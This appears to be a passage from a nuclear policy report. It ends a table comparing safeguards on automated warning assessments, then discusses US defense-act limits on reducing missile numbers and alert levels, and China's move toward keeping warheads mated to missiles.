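| System may only cancel alarms | No | No | No | None known |
| False assessments in exercises | Measures it | Can reveal shared errors | No | None known |
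| Fail-safe reviews | Yes, before a warning | Can reveal shared systems | No | US review, required in 2022 and finished in 2024 |
| International safeguards | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | No | US-China incident channel agreed in September 2026, but no detailed rules for assessments |
| Waiting for detonations | No | No | For launch decisions, mostly | No US commitment |

The earlier American, British and French pledges to keep people involved in informing nuclear decisions also cover assessments, but they do not require any of these arrangements.

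American law has moved toward keeping land-based missiles numerous and ready. The defense act signed on 18 December 2025 permanently requires at least 400 deployed missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the act also adopted a House provision that restricts spending on lowering their alert level. The House bill and the Senate committee's version for fiscal year 2027 both limited reductions in alert levels, according to the center's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) and *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026).

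These provisions would obstruct a plan to remove the missiles or make them slower to launch. As summarized, they do not govern when a president orders a launch, so a president could probably adopt a policy of waiting without a new law.

Acton explains that China historically stored warheads separately from missiles in peacetime, which prevented it from launching at short notice. The Pentagon now believes that China keeps part of its force on high alert, with warheads already on the missiles, and expects this practice to become more common.
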